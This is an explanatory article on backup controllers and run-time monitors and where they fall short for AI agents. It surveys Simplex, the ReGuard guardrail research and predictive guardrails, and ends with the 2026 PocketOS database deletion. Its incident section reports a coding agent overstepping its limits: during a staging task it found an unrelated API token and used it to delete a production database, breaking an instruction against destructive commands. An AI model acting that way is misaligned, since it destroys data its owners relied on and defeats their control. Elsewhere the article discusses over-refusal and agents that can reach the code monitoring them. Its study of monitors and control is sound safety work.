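# Limits of backup controllers for open-ended and highly capable AI agents

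## How a backup controller works and what it requires

A backup controller is a simple, trusted decision-maker that takes over from a more capable but unverified controller before harm becomes unavoidable. Engineers use one when they want the performance of a capable controller but cannot prove that it is safe. The capable controller acts as long as its actions leave a way back to safety, and the backup takes over when the next action might not. Engineers developed this design for factories, aircraft and robots. Researchers now want to apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model or another learned system that carry out tasks by taking their own actions. These agents may work in software, markets or strategic conflict, where it is much less clear which states are safe and whether a way back exists.

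In this literature, a policy is any rule that picks an action for each situation. A system with a backup controller has two policies and a monitor. The task policy does the job and is capable but unverified. The backup policy, which some authors call a recovery or fallback policy, is trusted and takes over to prevent failure. The monitor decides at each step whether the task policy may act or the backup must take over.

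### From Simplex to black-box Simplex

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. It was meant for cases such as a line manager refusing a proven improvement because the last code change had brought the whole process down. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. Audience members could improve the balancing by rewriting the control software while it ran, but no bug they put in could make it worse.

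*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses a sorting program to illustrate why a simple component can keep a complicated one in check. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, a slow and simple method, and also have a much faster program that they cannot verify. They run the fast program first, but it may only rearrange the items in a list, not add, change or delete any, and it must finish within a set time. A short verified routine then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct regardless of what does the fast sorting, so a human could take the fast program's place.

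A controller that steers a machine is harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is the right one. Sha's method checks only whether the state after the command would still lie within the range that the simple controller can handle. It blocks any command that might take the machine outside that range and runs every other command, even a poor one.

With this design, engineers have to prove that the monitor and the backup are safe, rather than the task policy. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), verifying safety therefore gets no harder as the task policy grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat the work when they change the policy. This makes the design attractive for AI. The paper also recounts how, in May 2016, a system of this type pulled an F-16 out of a dive after its student pilot had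 passed out. For self-driving cars, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes supervisors that must bring a failing vehicle to a "minimal-risk condition" and keep it safe on the way there.

In the original Simplex design, engineers work out in advance the region of states from which the backup policy can prevent failure. The monitor gives the backup control when the task policy proposes an action that would take the system outside that region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues) gives three ways to build that test: shrink the region by the most that the state can change in one step, simulate the next step, or compute every state that the step could lead to. In the original design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own version returns control to the task policy, for instance when a simulation shows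 that the backup would not have to take over again within a set number of steps.

Working out the region in advance requires proving what the backup can do, which may be too difficult for a complicated backup. Black-box Simplex, a version from 2021, replaces that proof with more checking at run time. Each time the task policy proposes an action, the monitor uses a model of the system to predict the states that could result, and the backup policy supplies a plan for getting from there to a state in which the system can rest. The monitor then checks the proposed action followed by the plan. If no possible outcome passes through failure, the action goes ahead and the monitor stores the plan. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the action and carries out the stored plan from an earlier successful check.

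Neither policy needs its own proof here, because a bad plan from the backup fails the monitor's check. This property has attracted people who want to put a verified gate in front of powerful AI. Engineers must instead trust the monitor and its model. The monitor has to run the model forward at every step, fast enough for the result to be useful, and it will approve bad plans if the model is wrong.

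### The rule and the proof

To state the guarantee exactly, let s be the state of the system, a an action, and β the backup policy, so that β(s) is the action the backup takes in state s.

- U is the failure set, the states that must never occur: the car has hit the wall, or the infusion pump has given the patient a lethal dose.
- N(s, a) is the dynamics model. It contains every state that the system could be in, up to and including the next check, if action a begins in state s. It is a set because disturbances and other actors can push the outcome in different directions.
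- C is the safe set, the states in which the system can stay indefinitely under the backup policy. No state in C belongs to U, and N(s, β(s)) ⊆ C for every s in C.
- R is the set of recoverable states. A state belongs to R if, with β in control, every possible path reaches C in finite time and none touches U on the way. Every state in C is also in R.

A parked aircraft makes a simple safe set. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) uses the states with altitude zero and speed zero, and the backup policy there is to do nothing. The gap between "not failing" and "recoverable" is what makes the monitor necessary. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, to take an example from Hobbs and colleagues, has not crashed, but no braking will save it. (They use "safe set" for all the states that a controller can keep out of failure, so their term covers what is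 here called R.)

The monitor lets the task policy's action a go ahead in state s only if

N(s, a) ⊆ R,

that is, only if every possible next state is recoverable. Otherwise the system carries out β(s).

We can show by induction that the rule keeps the system out of failure states at every check. The system starts in R, which contains no failure states. Suppose it is in R at some check. If the monitor allows the task policy's action, the rule guarantees that every possible next state is in R. If the backup acts instead, the next state lies on one of the paths that made the current state recoverable. That path leads to C without touching U, so the next state is also in R. The system is therefore in R at the next check, and at every check after that.

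The argument doesn't depend on how the task policy chose its action, so the policy could be a neural network, a tired operator or an adversary trying to cause a crash. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves the same kind of result for requirements that unfold over time, again for any task policy. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a version in PVS, a program that checks proofs. To apply their rule, an engineer must show that the system starts out safe, that the monitored task controller stays safe and hands over only in states the backup can handle, and that the backup stays safe from there.

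If engineers leave some recoverable states out of R, the backup intervenes more often than it needs to and the system loses performance, but the induction fails if they include states that are not recoverable.

### A braking car

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) toward a stationary obstacle. The task policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The backup policy brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops, and the monitor checks every 0.5 s. Let d be the gap in meters and v the speed in m/s. The failure set is d < 0, a collision. The safe set is v = 0 with d ≥ 0, since a stopped car with its brakes on stays where it is. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 meters, so a state is recoverable when d ≥ v²/10, which at 20 m/s means a gap of at least 40 m.

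Forty meters is too late for a takeover, however, because the monitor looks only every half-second. In the worst case the task policy accelerates the whole time until the next check. The car then covers

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and reaches 21 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes

21² / (2 × 5) = 44.1 m.

The monitor may therefore leave the task policy in control only if the gap is at least 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m. Otherwise, the backup must take over at once. The safe-distance formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the same distance if the vehicle ahead is standing still.

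Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car still covers 10.25 m before the next check, but stopping from 21 m/s takes 21²/(2 × 3) = 73.5 m, so the true takeover distance is 83.75 m. A monitor still set to 5 m/s² hands over 29.4 m too late. At a gap of 60 m, it leaves the task policy in control, although a car at 20 m/s on this road needs 66.7 m to stop and can no longer stop in time. At a gap of 54.35 m, with the task policy accelerating as hard as it can, the backup starts to brake 44.1 m from the obstacle and the car hits it at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

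In this crash, the guarantee is false because N(s, a) left out the states that a wet road produces. The monitor applied its rule correctly, no other component malfunctioned, and the proof contains no error. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

If the monitor's model fails, the task policy may not be cautious on its own. Phan and colleagues trained neural networks to balance a simulated pendulum. For some of the networks, a filter replaced every unrecoverable action during training with a recoverable one, and the network learned from the replacement. From 1,000 random starting positions, those networks proposed an unrecoverable action in every run. Networks that had instead received a penalty for each unrecoverable proposal made none. A pendulum is a small test, but it suggests that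 a task policy can learn its task with a backup in place without learning to avoid the states the backup protects it from. Hobbs and colleagues recommend the backup design as a way to add confidence, but they still want some confidence in the main controller itself.

### Four requirements

The car stops in time on a dry road because four things are true of it. The eight cases ahead turn on how many of the four still hold when the task policy is an AI agent or the setting is a market or a conflict:

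1. Someone can write down the failure set and the safe set.
2. The dynamics model covers what can happen.
3. The takeover comes early enough for recovery.
4. The backup keeps its authority to act.

Writing down the two sets is easy for a car, since a gap and a speed are enough to tell whether it has crashed and whether it is at rest. It is also easy for many robots, and *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) relies on the fact that slowing down can bring them into a known safe set. An agent that works in software often has no equivalent of standing still. If it stops halfway through moving a database, the half-moved database may be worse than the old one or the new one. A trading program that stops trading still owns what it has bought, and when a country freezes its forces in a crisis, its opponent can still act.

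Specifying the failure set is no easier. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, imagine a chatbot that helps a child prepare food. Its advice to "take a bowl" becomes dangerous if the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave, and nobody can list every such hazard by hand. Other requirements concern the order of events, such as approval before payment, and cannot be checked from the present state alone. For these, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* defines failure over histories instead of single states. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe a "specification bottleneck" and judge that for many open-ended tasks it is difficult even to specify what a safe general-purpose model would be.

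Engineers can use a weaker substitute for a written failure set. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, the rented computers on which companies run their services. The gate strictly enforces a procedure for admitting changes, but it gives only probabilistic assurance that an admitted change is the right one. This is much weaker than the condition N(s, a) ⊆ R.

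A dynamics model has to cover other actors as well as the weather. If the obstacle is not stationary but a car also doing 20 m/s, and it never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it will roll at least 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m before it stops. Under that assumption, the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues lets the following car come as close as 29.35 m. If the car in front brakes harder than assumed, the inductive proof no longer holds. Assuming a higher limit is safer but leads to more timid driving. With no limit at all, the following car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limit.

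No regulator can set a comparable number for the people an AI system deals with. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that the system has no access to people's beliefs, intentions or ways of making decisions, and they conclude that its safety should hold for any conceivable human behavior. They also report that this kind of pessimism has often made robots overcautious in ordinary encounters.

For agents built on language models, the difficulty starts with the state s itself. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) observes that the control flow of such an agent lacks any explicit representation of state, and it treats adapting ideas like Simplex to language-driven controllers as an open question. Adding an explicit world model helps only if the model is right. Zheng and colleagues warn that later reasoning may be formally correct about a world model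 that is physically wrong. A further problem in markets and conflicts is that other actors respond to the controls. Traders change their behavior when they expect a halt, and an opponent has reason to look for moves that the model leaves out.

The car can still stop from 40 m away, but the backup has to take over at 54.35 m. The extra 14.35 m covers the half-second between checks, and designers can easily overlook it. Slagel and colleagues studied a similar problem, a vehicle that must stop short of a wall, and found the limit on the time between checks only while constructing the proof. The monitor also needs information about the system's current state. Phan and colleagues assume in their proofs that the full state is available, and acknowledge that reconstructing it from past observations is error-prone. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a method that,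 when sensors become unreliable, switches to a backup that uses only the measurements that remain trustworthy. The method restricts normal operation beforehand so that this backup is always available.

Sha and colleagues proposed measuring the safety margin of a stepwise system, such as software, by the number of hazardous states it must pass through before an accident, much as a car's margin is measured by distance. The childproof cap on a medicine bottle adds one such state, because the user has to push the cap down before it will turn. Many of a software agent's commands can cause an accident without passing through any such state. An agent with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones with a single command, so a monitor that checks the result is too late. The monitor has to check the command before it runs, when its effects can only be predicted. In a market, prices can move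 a long way between two checks, and in a conflict an opponent may hide the signs that the monitor needs.

Authority is the easiest of the four to take for granted. The 44.1 m braking distance assumes that the backup can work the brakes. If the task policy can disconnect them, no gap is large enough to be safe. Sha and colleagues addressed this by routing all of the task software's outside communication through the safety unit, which they called a necessary condition for locking that software into a safe state. Thirteen years later, Sha put protection first among the properties that engineers must verify, meaning that faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the simple one. The handover can also go wrong. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* notes that the logic for switching between redundant systems has its own failure modes, which receive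 too little attention in the research literature.

Zheng and colleagues describe the aim as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but its power to affect the physical world depends on the monitor. In a car, wiring can enforce that separation because the driving software can act only through the throttle, steering and brakes. A software agent may hold passwords, start programs on other machines or edit the code that monitors it, and blocking one of these channels leaves the others open. A market regulator can stop trading only where it has authority, and in a conflict between states no backup policy has authority over both sides. The claim that verification gets no harder as the task policy becomes more complex therefore depends on the set of channels staying fixed, and a more capable agent may be able to add to it.

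## A learned recovery policy for language-model agents

Most safety software for language models has a monitor but no backup policy. This software, which developers call a guardrail, checks what a model is about to output and blocks anything that looks harmful, so the chatbot does not answer or the agent does not act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argued that blocking is not enough once a model acts in the world. They built a guardrail called ReGuard that takes over with actions of its own, and tested it in simulated driving and shopping. ReGuard is probably the most direct attempt so far to give language-model agents a full backup controller.

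### When refusing to act is unsafe

Suppose a language model is steering a car toward an obstacle at high speed, and a guardrail blocks its next command. The block leaves nobody steering, so the car crashes. Blocking suits a chatbot because withholding a harmful text leaves the world unchanged, but a car keeps moving after its command is blocked. Refusal amounts to a backup policy of doing nothing, so it works only in states where doing nothing is safe, such as when an aircraft is parked.

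Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, object to refusal on different grounds. They argue that whether deleting an account is harmful depends on what the user authorized, which the model cannot tell from the text it reads. A model trained to refuse therefore learns to react to suspicious wording, so it refuses legitimate tasks and still carries out dangerous commands that sound ordinary. They propose restricting each agent to the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage an agent can do but gives it no way to recover from a situation that is already dangerous.

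Good evidence also supports stopping. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users meant no harm but left out something important. Telling the agents to quit if they could not rule out bad consequences raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, although the model quit 72% of the tasks. A language model assigned the scores.

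These results are compatible with the argument for recovery. An agent that stops before it gives the wrong person access to a house has changed nothing, and it can ask the user what they meant. Stopping becomes dangerous when the system keeps moving by itself or when the agent has already completed part of a task.

### From a failure margin to a monitor and a backup

Pandya and colleagues define failure using a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far state s is from failure and is negative when s is a failure. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in the driving test, and the user's budget minus the cart total in the shopping test.

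The safety value function V gives the smallest margin that the system will have from now on if it acts as well as possible:

V(s) = max over policies π of ( min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) ).

If V(s) is zero or more, some policy can avoid failure forever from state s. Pandya and colleagues call the set of all such states the "maximal safe set". This set corresponds to the recoverable states R from the previous section when the backup is the best possible policy.

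In the braking-car example, let the margin be the gap d to the obstacle. The best policy is braking, which stops the car in v²/10 meters, so V = d − v²/10. At 20 m/s with a gap of 50 m, V is 10, because the car can stop with 10 m to spare. If the task policy accelerates for the next half-second, the car travels 10.25 m and then needs 44.1 m to stop. The value of accelerating is therefore 50 − 10.25 − 44.1 = −4.35, which means the car is recoverable now but would not be after accelerating.

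The value of taking action a in state s, with s′ as the next state, is

Q(s, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), V(s′) }, and V(s) is the highest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Knowing Q provides both a monitor and a backup policy. The monitor allows a proposed action if its Q is positive. The backup policy picks the action with the highest Q. In the example, accelerating scores −4.35 and braking scores 10, so the monitor blocks the acceleration and the backup policy brakes.

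When an action can have several outcomes, Pandya and colleagues average V over them. A likely good outcome can then outweigh an unlikely crash, so averaging is weaker than the recoverability rule, which requires every possible outcome to be recoverable. Averaging makes no difference in their driving test, where the same steering from the same position always has the same result.

An agent built on a language model receives a text description of the state s, not s itself, so ReGuard has to estimate Q from text. It does this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that Pandya and colleagues trained further. Such a model normally gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and ReGuard uses those scores as values of Q. If "C" stands for "steer left", training adjusts the score of "C" until it matches the margin the car would keep after steering left.

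The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions in a simulator and learns from the results. After each action the simulator reports the new margin, and the network moves its estimate toward

(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), highest Q in the next state }, with γ = 0.99.

The factor γ mixes in a little of the immediate margin, because standard training methods cannot otherwise solve the equation for Q. For driving, Pandya and colleagues added a goal to the formula, so that a state has a positive value only if the car can reach the end of the track from there without failing. Training took 66 hours on one graphics card. The guardrail does not need access to the task policy's internals, so the same copy can guard different models.

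### The driving test

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s and cannot brake. Every half-second, the model reads a description of the car's position and heading, two fixed obstacles and the edges of the track. It then answers a multiple-choice question: steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive alone, so these results measure ReGuard's backup policy without a task policy to protect:

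| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the guardrail that saw the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step training, graded with the correct answers | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, graded by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The version that received the true state as numerical coordinates sets a rough ceiling for the others. It failed in 13.2% of runs, and in some of those the car may have started where no steering could have prevented failure. ReGuard, working from text alone, came within eight percentage points of that version's success rate.

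The two systems with one-step training learned from a grade for each answer instead of from what happened later. This worked well when the true-state version supplied the correct answers for grading, but success fell to 44.4% when another language model had to judge whether an answer was safe. ReGuard's advantage seems to come largely from the simulator, which shows what each action leads to and makes a judge unnecessary. GPT-4o and GPT-5 date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would drive.

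### Taking over too late

Pandya and colleagues then tested ReGuard with three open-weight models of increasing size. It took over only when its monitor rejected a model's steering, and it achieved the highest success rate with all three. For comparison, they built a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a well-known guardrail, and trained it on 200,000 driving examples labeled only by whether the very next state was a crash. This monitor had no backup policy, so it ended the simulation when it predicted a crash, which is not an option for a real car at speed. It had the lowest failure rate of all, but no more runs reached the goal than without a guardrail.

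Success did not improve substantially when Pandya and colleagues gave this monitor a good backup policy, the one-step driver that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when driving alone.

The geometry of the track explains why. The car has a turning radius of 12 m and travels 5 m between decisions, and each obstacle is a circle with a radius of 10 m. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle must begin its turn at least √(22² − 12²) − 10 = 8.4 m from the edge to get past. A monitor that looks one step ahead, even if it predicts every next state correctly, raises no alarm until the edge is less than 5 m away, when no steering can prevent the crash. Because the car may drive straight on for another 5 m before the next check, the backup has to take over at any gap below 13.4 m.

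ReGuard avoids this error because its monitor estimates the car's whole future course. The monitor and backup also learn together, so the alarm should come early enough for the backup to act.

### Overestimating the backup

ReGuard's monitor has a different weakness. It often approves actions that its backup can't recover from. Pandya and colleagues compared the monitor's decisions with what happened when the backup took over after the proposed action. The monitor approved 99% of the actions after which the backup kept the car safe, but it also approved 44% of those after which the backup failed (a true negative rate of 0.56).

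The monitor was much better at predicting what an ideal driver could do. Its judgments of which states were still recoverable matched those of the true-state version almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99 out of 1. But V describes the best possible policy, and the one that has to take over and rescue the car is learned and imperfect.

The monitor therefore treats some states as recoverable when an ideal backup could recover from them but ReGuard cannot. The proof in the previous section fails in those states, as it did in the wet-road example. Training the monitor to predict what ReGuard itself can recover from would address the problem, though the monitor would probably intervene more often. Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, but they point to statistical methods that could bound a learned controller's error after training.

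### Shopping and giving advice

In the shopping test, an agent in a simulated web shop must bring a cart of up to ten items under $50 by removing at most five before checkout. ReGuard succeeded from 7 of 8 starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded from 7, without training for the task, while three small Llama models succeeded from 4 or 5. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B removed items without accounting for the larger ones that would still be in the cart at checkout.

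The test has only eight carts, and ReGuard leads the best small models by two. The task is also simple enough that a short sorting program could save every cart that can be saved by removing the five most expensive items. Pandya and colleagues suggest that large models may already have learned how to recover in tasks common on the web. Doing nothing is dangerous in this test only because checkout follows automatically. In an ordinary shop, an agent could refuse to pay, and the user would lose only time.

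In the third test the model only gives advice. Another language model plays the human driver and decides how to steer after reading a sentence from the adviser. One simulated user has no special instructions. The other listens only if the advice sounds urgent and otherwise does something different from what the adviser recommends. Pandya and colleagues compared advice at every step with advice only when ReGuard's monitor objected to the user's plan:

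| Advice | Ordinary user: success / failure | User who needs urgency: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% / 54.7% | 26.4% / 67.8% |
| ReGuard, when its monitor objected | 64.2% / 25.4% | 41.6% / 57.1% |
| Untrained Llama-3.2-1B, at every step | 82.4% / 16.6% | 42.9% / 56.7% |
| ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 46.5% |

"Only when its monitor objected" still meant 62.1% of steps with the ordinary user and 72.4% with the other.

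These numbers measure persuasion more than recovery, because the adviser's instructions already contained the correct steering command. The instructions also included the fact that the second user would respond only to urgency, but nearly half the runs with that user still failed under constant advice from ReGuard. Knowing the right action was not enough, because the adviser has no authority over the car.

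### How far the results reach

The test worlds meet most of the requirements for a backup controller by design. Two coordinates and a heading describe the driving state completely, and the text contains all three, so the experiments avoid the lack of an explicit state that Yu and colleagues saw as an obstacle to using Simplex with language-driven agents. The obstacles in the test worlds do not move or react. ReGuard is also trained and tested in the same simulator, so the experiments cannot show what happens when the model of the world is wrong.

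Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator as a limitation, because many tasks have no simulator that reliably shows whether an action led to harm. ReGuard learned to avoid crashes from simulated ones, but an agent that handles a company's email would need a simulator of the people who read the email.

The failure margin is just as demanding. Distance and money make good margins because they shrink as trouble approaches, so the network can detect that it is heading the wrong way. Many failures of software agents give no such warning. For example, no obvious measure shows an agent getting closer to publishing a password before it sends the message. A network could learn from a yes-or-no signal of failure, but someone would still have to supply a reliable detector.

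ReGuard also learns only one definition of failure and must be retrained for a new one. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to remove this restriction for robot arms by training one network that takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". In a pick-and-place task with camera images, their filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful runs fell from 100% to 40%. In a separate test that drove the arm toward the forbidden object, the arm hit familiar objects in 26% of runs and unfamiliar ones in 52%.

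Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could be used to define failure. They showed 11 models images of robot scenes together with a constraint. The most accurate model overall recognized only 56.4% of the failures, and several recognized almost none because they labeled nearly everything safe. The researchers therefore went back to measuring distances in the simulator.

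Another weakness of filters like these is the internal representation, or latent state, they operate on. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state. The filter must then treat them alike, so it either blocks a safe action or allows a dangerous one. Errors in the learned model that predicts the next latent state also carry over into the safety value. To address this, *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing predictions with what the robot then observes and making the filter more cautious when the two disagree. This helps only if the errors show up before the dangerous moment.

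### Reachability inside a sentence

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applied the same mathematics to text generation a month before ReGuard. The state is the model's internal representation of the latest token, and a text counts as a failure if an offensive-language classifier rejects it. The value function estimates whether the text will become offensive if the model simply continues. The more cautious of the method's two versions gave an average of 7 to 10 tokens' warning.

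Stopping is safe here because an unfinished sentence harms nobody. Karnik and Bansal also built a backup that nudges the model's internal representation toward states with a higher safety value. They tested it on prompts that had led to offensive text. With the cautious version, 54% to 85% of the new texts passed, depending on the model, compared with 12% to 48% for two earlier methods.

The classifier that defined failure during training also graded the results, so steering could make a text pass by turning it into nonsense. One steered completion included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of "a 5000mm snowstorm". Coherence scores fell for most of the models. A backup that maximizes a margin moves as far as it can from the written definition of failure, and its objective does not protect anything the definition leaves out.

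### Guardrails that predict consequences

For agents that use computers, most work in 2026 has focused on better monitors. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the short-term and long-term risks of an action and reports them to the agent, which can then change its plan. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses sequences of actions that look harmless individually but gradually lead to danger. Its guardrail takes an average of 25 milliseconds per call, so predicting risks need not be slow.

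It is less certain whether the predictions are good enough. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested four models with no predictions, with predictions as optional advice, and with a guardrail that could block actions. On office-style digital tasks, the guardrail raised all four models' safety scores by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100, but used about 6.3 times as many tokens as working without predictions. Optional advice lowered two models' scores. On simulated household tasks, the guardrail raised the share of tasks completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three.

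Several of the predictors missed many more risks when they had to look beyond the next action. This is a serious problem for a backup controller, because the driving test showed that a monitor has to look several steps ahead to leave time for recovery. Violations still occurred later in the task even when Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported the true result.

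They also inverted the predictions for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. Compared with the genuine predictions, this raised its safety score from 85.1 to 90.1 but cut its task completion score from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score alone can make a broken guardrail look good. The blocking guardrail in these tests had no recovery policy. It sent rejected actions back to the agent for revision, so the untrusted task policy in effect had to act as its own backup.

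In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) come closer to the guarantee of a classical backup controller. They describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has confirmation for a change. From logs of earlier work, they estimate how each type of command changes those facts, with a margin for statistical error. They then calculate the highest probability of harm that any agent could cause with the permitted commands, and forbid commands until that probability falls below a chosen limit. They assume the worst outcome for any command that never occurred in a given situation in the logs, so the logs need not contain any accidents.

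The resulting bound covers every agent behind the filter, including a new model that replaces the old one. In a simulated file system, Baheri and Wei ran a scripted agent and six setups of small language models for 150 tasks each, with attackers' instructions hidden in some of the files. None of the seven caused harm in any of the 1,050 tasks with the filter, while the worst caused harm in 84.7% of its tasks without it. The filter also raised one model's success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the filter blocked its command, the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped.

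The proof requires an engineer to choose facts that capture everything relevant about the past and to list every possible result of each command. It also assumes a command called HALT, which hands control to a human and is safe in every state where harm has not yet occurred. That assumption holds in the simulated file system, but ReGuard's car has no such command, and neither does an agent that has moved half of a database.

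## Deleted data and the limits of rollback

Unlike a car, a computer system can often return to an earlier state. If an operator has saved a copy of that state, restoring it may be all the recovery needed after a mistake. This method, called rollback, would be an excellent backup policy for software agents if it always worked, because every state with an intact copy behind it would be recoverable. In two incidents in 2026, an agent deleted important files that nobody had asked it to delete, and the owner got everything back. In one of them, nobody knew for two days that recovery was possible.

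### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live database its customers relied on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026), written by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

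The agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database. It searched for an API token, a password that lets a program send commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete production data. The agent deleted the volume with one command in nine seconds, and Railway required no confirmation.

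When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction that prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behavior, but the instruction did not stop the agent from running the command.

The two companies agree that the token could delete anything in the account, but they disagree about whether Railway offered more limited ones. Crane says every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

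They also describe the backups differently. Railway kept a customer's scheduled backups in the same volume as the data, and Crane found that both had disappeared. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion spread to the backups and made them "look unavailable" on the customer's screen. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite in case a data center fails, even for customers who haven't set up backups. In its statements, Railway mentions both kinds but doesn't specify which one the recovered data came from.

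More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he reached its chief executive, Jake Cooper, and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Both men confirmed this, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Abdelwahab states that PocketOS got all its data back. Reports that the company permanently lost three months of reservations therefore describe how things looked on Saturday, before the recovery.

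Restoring the database returned the missing records but could not undo Saturday's disruption. People arrived that day to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane put the three-month-old backup into service and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Nobody knew whether the data was recoverable

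Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, and that the company's 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through its website. The employee did not mention disaster backups.

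A monitor following the rule N(s, a) ⊆ R would have needed to know, before the command ran, whether the data could be recovered. The documentation and the support staff indicated that it could not, but Cooper's team then recovered it in half an hour. A cautious monitor would have blocked the command, which would have been the right decision even though the data was recoverable. But the case shows that recoverability in software can depend on copies and procedures that even the host's staff do not know about.

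After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to deletions through its API and delayed the deletion of backups too. If an equally careless agent ran the same command now, the system would be recoverable for two days. However, Railway's *Backups* page still lists as a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all backups.

The new window also covers only deleted volumes, though losing records to a command inside the database would look much the same to a business. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad reported that such a command had wiped a business's live records, and asked Railway to check the disaster backups that had apparently saved PocketOS. The reply on Railway's forum was that the volume was intact, the command was valid, and Railway could not reverse individual database commands. The customer had saved a copy of the damaged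 database's files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the database's log.

### The law professor's files

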